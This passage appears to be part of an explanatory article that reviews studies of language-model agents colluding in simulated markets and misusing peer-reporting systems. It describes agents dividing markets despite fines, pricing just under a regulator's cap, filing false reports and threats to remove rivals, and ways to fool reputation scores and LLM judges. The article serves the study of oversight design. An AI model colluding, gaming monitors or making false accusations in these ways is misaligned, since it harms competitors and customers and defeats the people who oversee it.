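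GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the prohibition in its prompt than with no rule, but the graph lowered the average tier in every configuration. Runs of the same configuration are not fully independent, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also ran a test that counts each configuration as a single observation. If the graph had no effect, the probability that all six would change in the same direction is 2/64, or about 0.03. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the six configurations contain only three models.

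Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that some differences between agents weaken collusion in a pricing game, such as one being patient and the other short-sighted. But two patient models of different sizes still raised prices by 21%.

The threat of penalties alone did not stop the firms from breaking the rules. In 81 of the 90 runs with the governance graph, the Controller took at least one enforcement action, and on average the first took effect around the fifth round. Over the 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or almost five fines per run. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned only 30 credits and used 24 of them.

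### When a fine outweighs the gain

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues base their design on a condition for deterrence. It resembles the earlier calculation for fines in an electronic institution, but leaves out mistaken fines:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected size of the penalty. In the example, dividing the market adds about 356 to a firm's profit per round, and a fine at the lowest rate costs it 630. Collusion is unprofitable if the firm is fined in at least 356/630, or about 57%, of the rounds in which it colludes. At the 75% rate, the fine is 1,350 and the threshold falls to 26%. At the 100% rate, the threshold is 20%.

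Both sides of the inequality have to cover the same period. A warning costs nothing, so a firm that divides the market for five rounds before its first fine has gained about 1,780 and is still better off after paying a fine of 630.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes penalties against human cartels in the same terms, as a way to make collusion pay less than compliance. This works on a language model only if the model pursues profit, can roughly estimate p and S, and changes its behaviour accordingly. In this experiment, the prompt supplied the profit goal. The firms could learn about p and S from the notices and their own losses, but the experiment does not show that any firm made such a calculation.

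Agents with other goals may respond differently. In one study from *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), set in a simulated society, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid.

Even agents with an incentive to comply do not always do so. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents compete for points by choosing what to post. Nine of ten agents in a tournament would have scored higher without their harmful picks. Yet agents picked harmful content 63.3% of the time after losing a post to moderation, compared with 34.5% after a clean round. These rates give no sign that removals deterred harmful posts. They also do not prove that removals encouraged them, because agents that often post harmful content also lose the most posts.

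*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models with people in a game about contributing to a common pool. Once players could punish each other, people's final-round contributions rose by about twelve tokens, while the models' fell slightly. In *Law in Silico* (2025), by contrast, simulated crime rates fell as the model's prompt conveyed harsher punishment, though this tests the response to a description of punishment rather than to an actual loss.

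The deterrence condition also assumes that agents follow their current incentives. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that collusion between language-model agents can continue after the incentive that produced it is gone, because it persists in the agents' memory. Firms in the Cournot market also keep notes from round to round, so a fine may have to change a strategy already recorded in those notes.

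### Separating the fine from the notice

Besides changing the firms' profits, the governance graph added a notice to every prompt with the firm's status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. The advice was to diversify across products, which directly lowers both measures behind the tier score. A firm that followed this advice would get a low tier even if all the fines were zero.

The published notices could differ widely from the penalties applied. In round 25 of a GPT-5 Mini run, a firm read that penalties were being applied to its profits at a rate of 100%, although the most recent penalty had been in round 11. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) contrasts deterrence with the theory that people obey rules because they see the authority behind them as legitimate. If that theory holds for a model, a notice about "regulatory oversight" could change the model's behaviour without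 any fine.

Testing notices without fines and fines without notices would separate their effects, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report neither regime. The closest substitute is an experiment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), in which two firms set prices instead of quantities. The results are on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. With a prompt that encouraged high prices, the index was 0.57 without intervention, 0.24 when the prompt warned that the market was monitored, and 0.08 when an undisclosed penalty reduced the firms' profits.

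A penalty can therefore work through profits alone, at least in that market. Garra searched the firms' plans and found no clear sign that they had recognised the penalty. The experiment used one model, with seven runs per condition. Its penalty rose gradually with overpricing, whereas the governance graph's fines begin only after a threshold. The experiment supports the idea that fines have an effect of their own, but it cannot show how much of the drop from 3.1 to 1.8 they caused.

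Fines did little to reduce collusion in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a language model acted as a "Warden" that could fine firms in a similar pricing game. With two firms, an index of collusive profit fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, and with three it rose from 0.15 to 0.31. But the Warden had instructions to fine as little as possible, and the fines for two firms averaged about 4% of profits. Without fines, these firms earned 27.4 per round, versus 22.3 under competition, so collusion accounted for roughly 18% of their profits. The deterrence condition would predict that fines so much smaller than the gain from collusion fail.

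The same paper weakens the case against written prohibitions. When told to avoid collusion, GPT-5.4 lowered its average price from 1.55 to 1.47, the competitive price. The same instruction led a small DeepSeek model to raise its average price from 1.67 to 1.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. That holds for the three models they tested as a group, but not for each one individually.

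Their comparison also favours the governance graph because they tuned its fine rates and other settings in trial runs, discarding versions that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the settings and collected new runs for the results, which guards against selecting a lucky outcome. But the written prohibition was a single fixed text, and they describe no similar search for a better one.

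### Collusion that the score does not register

The tier score measures how output is divided, not how much the firms produce. In the competitive outcome of the example, each firm makes its two products in a ratio of 7 to 4. Suppose both firms keep this ratio but cut all output by a quarter, so that firm 1 makes 35 units of A and 20 of B, and firm 2 does the reverse:

| | Competition | Divided market | Output cut by a quarter |
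|---|---|---|---|
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 | 72.5 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,587.5 |
| Collusion tier | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Specialisation and concentration are exactly at their competitive levels, so the run falls into tier 0. Yet customers pay more than they do in the divided market. None of the Oracle's four signals tracks prices or total output. It might detect both firms cutting output in the same round, but the firms could make the cuts gradually. The written prohibition explicitly forbade restricting output, but the notices listed only synchronised changes, market division and concentration as monitored.

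The published results do not show whether firms moved in this direction. Profits fell by 16% compared with no rule, but that drop reflects both the fines and any change in competition. Average prices and output in each regime would show whether firms did.

The score can also flag firms that aren't colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) treats collusion as a strategy and tests whether firms punish a rival that stops cooperating. A firm that makes only its cheaper product because it never explored the alternative would reach a high tier without colluding. A fine might correct that mistake more easily than it would break up a cartel whose members punish each other for leaving.

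Some models learn to stay just inside a limit. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez) tested three models in a pricing game with a regulator that could log prices, request a revision or veto a price. When the regulator could veto prices, Claude Sonnet 4 moved to the competitive price. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under every intervention and priced just below the regulator's cap.

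Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing, and they call for deliberate searches for loopholes, such as states that the Oracle monitors poorly. Because the manifest contains the rules and the log records every action, a designer could trace a loophole to a particular setting and change that setting.

They also concede that a market of two firms leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. More firms could make the Oracle's task harder, but could also make collusion harder. In the pricing game of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%.

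## Peer reporting: agents that misuse the enforcement mechanism

In the simulated market, the Oracle opened cases from the market's own records, so no firm could get a rival fined by accusing it. Violations of many norms leave no such record. A platform that forbids misleading advertisements, for example, would have to read every advertisement to find the violations. Because this can cost too much, platforms often rely on users to report violations, and some users gain when the platform acts against others.

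Earlier theory mostly assumed this problem away. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out how to pay agents for monitoring each other. An agent pays one token to post something, and an agent that checks a posting earns a reward only if it finds a violation. If a fraction b of postings break the norm, the reward is 1/b tokens. If b is 0.1, a monitor earns ten tokens in one check out of ten, or one token per check on average.

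When violations are accidental, this scheme has an equilibrium in which agents check every posting and no violation gets through. Perfect enforcement cannot be an equilibrium if agents violate the norm on purpose, because certain detection would deter them all, and monitors would then earn nothing and stop checking. Alechina and colleagues prove that the designer can still make violations as rare as desired. But they assume that a monitor can back up its report with evidence that takes almost no time to check, so a false report achieves nothing.

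Deciding whether an advertisement is misleading often takes judgement, and checking takes work. In July 2026, researchers published an experiment on what language-model agents do when they can report one another under these conditions.

### Three environments

| Environment | What an agent does each round | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Social-media marketing | Posts an advertisement for its own product | One point for each of 64 simulated users who prefers its post |
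| Competing chatbots | Answers the same request as a randomly chosen opponent | One point for winning a vote of five simulated users |
| Fishery | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | One point per fish |

The researchers adapted the norms from Meta's advertising rules, OpenAI's usage policies and terms, and the United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and the main comparison averaged eight runs with different random seeds. Only half of the agents were meant to comply with the norms.

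In any round, an agent can report others by naming each target and giving a reason. The only penalty is removal, which lasts for the rest of the run. Every agent sees the list of removed agents, but not who reported them or whether anybody upheld the reports.

The researchers produced non-compliant agents in two ways. One was to finetune, or further train, the model Qwen3-Next on a mixture of bad advice and insecure code. This data was unrelated to reporting competitors, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more broadly.

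The other way was prompting. One prompt told agents to win at all costs and disregard ethics, without mentioning enforcement. A second hinted that the enforcement mechanism might help them get rid of competitors, and a third explicitly told them to use reports for this. The compliant agents in these runs had a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations they saw.

An agent's false reports are unsurprising when it was instructed to file them. The finetuned agents are more informative because nobody had suggested false reporting to them.

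### False reports against competitors

The simplest mechanism, called Naive, accepts any report against another agent still in the run and removes that agent, whether or not the accusation is true.

In the marketing and chatbot environments, the finetuned agents filed mostly false reports, so Naive removed compliant agents almost as fast as non-compliant ones. Repeating the experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced the same pattern.

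Some agents stated their motive in their reasoning. One planned to report a seller whose product competed with its own, because "it's always good to eliminate competition". *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this tactic as "bad-mouthing", the unfair negative assessment of competitors.

The gain from each false report can be small. If 16 sellers share the votes of 64 users, they average 4 points each, and removing one seller raises the average for the rest to about 4.3. But under Naive, an agent loses nothing by reporting, so even a small gain is worth having. Some agents also intimidated competitors in private messages by threatening to report them, or asked other agents to report a third party. In the fishery, some used the threat of a report as leverage.

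A reminder in the chatbot environment may have encouraged the behaviour. In early trials, agents seldom thought about reporting, even when an opponent's answer clearly broke the norms. The researchers then reminded all agents to consider how to improve their place on the leaderboard and whether to report their last opponent. Mentioning the two together could have suggested a connection, although the compliant agents read the same reminder and filed few false reports.

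### Accurate reports in the fishery

In the fishery, the same finetuned agents reported mostly real violators, probably because accurate reports served their interests there. Agents can see how much each of the others caught, and overfishing both breaks the norms and reduces everyone's future catch.

In the simulation, the lake holds at most 3,000 fish, and a stock of P fish grows by 0.3 × P × (1 − P/3000) per round. Growth peaks at 225 fish per round, when the stock is 1,500. At that level, sixteen fishers can each take about 14 fish per round without shrinking the stock, and one who takes 100 uses up the share of seven. The other fishers therefore usually gain most by removing a genuine violator.

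On this reading, the agents reported whoever stood in their way, and the environment determined whether the accusation was true. They had no general tendency to lie in reports. A designer who tested the mechanism only in the fishery would have concluded that even badly behaved agents report truthfully.

Other evidence for a strategic explanation is mixed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied procedures that pair participants according to the preferences they report. Language models mostly told the truth under two procedures where lying cannot help. Under procedures where lying can help, some got better partners by misreporting, but some lied to their own disadvantage. In the fishery, agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many indiscriminate reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

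Agents can also report honestly without being asked. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 24% of the agents in a mathematics experiment objected when others submitted fake proofs. Some checked the proofs themselves, warned their peers, or sent complaints through what they believed was a channel to the organisers. Nobody monitored that channel during the run, so these complaints had no effect on the cheats.

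### Checking reports and punishing false ones

The researchers compared Naive with four other mechanisms. In one, Checked, a small language model judges each report. It reads the norms, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a score of 1 leads to removal.

This blocks many false reports, but the agents that filed them can try again in the next round. Each check also requires another model's judgement because the platform, unlike Copperhollow's ledger, has no record of the truth to compare a claim with.

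Backfire adds a punishment by removing any reporter whose report the judge rejects. This soon removes agents that file many false reports, but it also removes compliant agents that make one honest mistake or whose correct report the judge wrongly rejects.

### Scoring the reporters

The remaining two mechanisms, RepVote and EscRepVote, give each reporter a reliability score. When an agent reports a target, the mechanism adds the reporter's current score to the target's suspicion total. Once the total reaches 2/3, the judge examines the target. The mechanism then updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total to zero.

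In RepVote, an agent with v reports that the judge upheld and f that it rejected has the score

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. An accurate report makes up for much of the damage a false one does to an agent's score, so an agent can mix the two and keep a fairly good score forever, a tactic the researchers call reputation laundering.

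EscRepVote makes false reports count more than accurate ones, and makes each false report count more than the last:

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

With the default k = 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

Suppose agent A makes an honest mistake in its first report and is right in every later one, while agent B alternates between accurate and false reports. If the judge makes no errors, their scores change as follows. The fourth column shows a version without escalation, in which every false report adds 3.

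| Reports judged | A, EscRepVote | B, RepVote | B, fixed penalty of 3 | B, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

A needs six accurate reports to get back to 2/3 after its mistake. B's score under EscRepVote ends at 1/9, so B alone would have to report the same target in six separate rounds to trigger a check. Under RepVote, two would be enough. Under both mechanisms, B's false reports reduce its influence, but B leaves the environment only if the judge upholds a report against it.

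The researchers prove that this difference grows over time. If an agent files false reports at a constant rate p, its RepVote score approaches 1 − p. With the fixed penalty, the score approaches (1 − p)/(1 + 2p), which is 0.25 for B. With escalation, it approaches zero for any p above zero, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit for accurate reports grows only linearly.

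The same formulas give the number of false reports that an agent can file without its score dropping below 2/3. Out of 300 reports, 100 can be false under RepVote, 42 with the fixed penalty and 9 under EscRepVote. A good score only gets a report checked, and the judge must still uphold it before the accused agent loses its place. But the judge can make mistakes. If it wrongly upheld 5% of false reports, 100 of them would remove five innocent agents on average, and nine would remove 0.45. The mechanism would also credit the reporter with an accurate report for each of these errors.

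Escalation keeps lowering the scores of honest agents that make occasional mistakes, but a run of 15 rounds is too short to show this. The proof covers any constant rate of rejected reports, even when the errors are honest. An agent whose reports are wrong 5% of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.38 after 400. A system that runs for months would need to let old mistakes expire, which would also help abusers who are willing to wait.

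### How the five mechanisms compare

An enforcement mechanism should remove violators and leave compliant agents alone. Its true-positive rate is the share of violators it has removed, and its false-positive rate is the share of compliant agents it has removed. If 16 agents break the norms and 16 comply, a mechanism that removes 12 violators and 4 compliant agents has a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%.

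The researchers plotted one rate against the other as each run progressed, and compared the area under the curve with the result of removing agents at random. A score of 1 means no better than random, and higher scores are better. The table shows the results for the finetuned agents and agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports.

| Mechanism | Marketing, finetuned | Chatbots, finetuned | Fishery, finetuned | Marketing, instructed | Chatbots, instructed | Fishery, instructed |
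|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

No mechanism is best in every case. Backfire does very well against agents instructed to abuse reports, because every false report they file can remove them. With finetuned chatbots it does worse than random removal, because it also removes compliant agents for their mistakes. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and agent type, and its lowest score was 1.77, so it is the safer choice for a designer who does not know what kind of agents to expect.

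The drawback of Backfire's severity is clearest in the marketing environment when agents are prompted to win at all costs. By the end of those runs, Backfire and EscRepVote had removed the same share of violators, but Backfire's false-positive rate was about twice EscRepVote's.

EscRepVote also used less of the judge's time than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations because it ignored reporters with poor records. With the instructed marketing agents, however, it used 71% more.

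Small differences in the table mean little. In a separate test of the penalty factor k, the same EscRepVote settings scored 3.40 for finetuned marketing agents with four seeds, compared with 2.76 with eight. In that test, a factor of 3 was best in six of nine combinations, and a factor of 1 was never best. The researchers attributed the three exceptions to chance.

### Why the scores need a judge

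A platform could try to avoid the work of judging by relying on reputation alone. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a system in which agents rate tools, services and other agents after using them. Cairn's score resembles RepVote's but applies to the agent or tool being rated. Each rating has a limited effect and loses half its weight every three days, and nobody checks whether it is true.

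The simulation used scripted agents, including slanderers who gave every peer the lowest rating. As long as slanderers were a minority, the system condemned almost no honest agents, because honest ratings outweighed the false ones. When there were nearly as many slanderers as honest agents, it condemned almost all the honest ones. The reporting experiment had about that balance, with half its agents non-compliant, so votes without a judge would be least useful there.

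Chard and colleagues also found that shutting out badly rated agents can stop the system from learning about them. When agents chose their partners at random, the system identified persistent liars perfectly. When agents refused to use any peer with a low or uncertain score, it identified hardly any, because peers that nobody used received no ratings. EscRepVote has a milder version of this problem. A reporter with a very low score seldom triggers a check, so it gets few chances to show that it has become reliable.

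### A judge that can be wrong

The judge in these mechanisms was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that the researchers chose because it is cheap. After each run, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, labeled which agents had broken the norms, and all the rates above depend on those labels. The researchers compared them with a more thorough analysis by GPT-5.4. In the marketing environment, GPT-5 mini flagged 258 of the 341 agents that GPT-5.4 classified as violators, and 17 of the other 555. Some removals counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct.

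The two judges also saw different evidence. GPT-5 mini could read the agents' reasoning, while the small judge saw only their actions, as a real platform would. So an agent that planned a deception but worded its advertisement carefully could count as a violator even though the small judge had no grounds to remove it.

A more serious problem is that the reporter writes part of what the judge reads. Chard and colleagues point out that short phrases hidden in a text can steer language models acting as judges. Cairn therefore instructs its judge to give the lowest rating to any content that tries to issue commands. The reporting experiment did not test such attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the judge directly.

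Plain repetition can mislead a model too. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) examined a meeting-scheduling task in which hostile agents posted on a shared message board that a participant was away all week. These were ordinary messages posted in the right place, and other agents believed them. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted the lie, the researchers removed messages that supported it, about 8 out of 17 per conversation, and questioned the agent again. One method of choosing which messages to remove left only 4% of the answers false. The researchers made this repair afterwards, already knowing which claim was false.

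Stronger models are better at noticing lies when they have several sources to compare. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a Claude model chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie eventually contradicted an honest report. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A stronger judge would cost more per report, and it would be better at noticing lies only where there are independent accounts of the same event.

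### Agents that return under a new name

Removal and low scores matter only if an agent can't start over with a new identity. Identities were fixed in the reporting experiment. Alechina and colleagues, however, had already noted that agents in open systems may leave and rejoin under a different identity, which is why their scheme does not depend on fines. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* calls this tactic whitewashing.

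EscRepVote would give agents a reason to take a new identity after making a false report. One false report lowers a newcomer's score from 2/3 to 1/3, and the agent then needs six accurate reports to recover. A new identity restores the score to 2/3 at once. The platform could start newcomers at a lower score, but reports from honest newcomers would then also have little effect.

One owner can also run many identities at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people. Running many agents isn't necessarily dishonest, but an owner could have several of them accuse the same target or vouch for one another.

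Manipulating an agent's reputation can be cheap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for publicly recording AI agents' identities and clients' feedback on blockchains. Its registry refuses feedback from an agent's own owner but does not require proof that a reviewer has used the agent. The median cost of creating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the two other blockchains in the study.

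| Blockchain | Reviewers that behaved like coordinated fake identities | Rated agents with no valid feedback once these reviews are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the registry cannot currently serve as a signal of trust. A reliability score for reporters would have the same weakness on any platform where a new identity costs less than the gain from a false report.

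### Agents without practice

None of the non-compliant agents had trained against the mechanisms. Some were finetuned on bad advice and insecure code, and the prompted ones had only their instructions. During a run, the agents could see who had disappeared but not which reports had succeeded, so they had little chance to learn what the judge would accept.

An agent trained over thousands of runs could learn which false accusations the judge upholds and file only those, which would raise its score with each innocent agent it removed. It could also file accurate reports first to build up credit for false ones. Under EscRepVote, six accurate reports offset one false report, 18 offset two and 36 offset three. The researchers' long-run proof assumes that agents file false reports at a constant rate, and they state that adaptive or coordinated agents might defeat a mechanism that withstands this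 simple strategy.

The agents' strategy still seems to have been crude. The rate of false reports hardly changed when the researchers raised the number of agents from 16 to 64 in the marketing and chatbot environments, or showed the marketing agents more of their rivals' posts. The researchers suggest that false reports may benefit agents whenever the mechanism allows them, or that the models may be unable to adjust to the amount of competition. If the second explanation is right, more capable agents could be more selective about whom they accuse and when, and it would take longer to identify them from a score based on the number of rejected reports.
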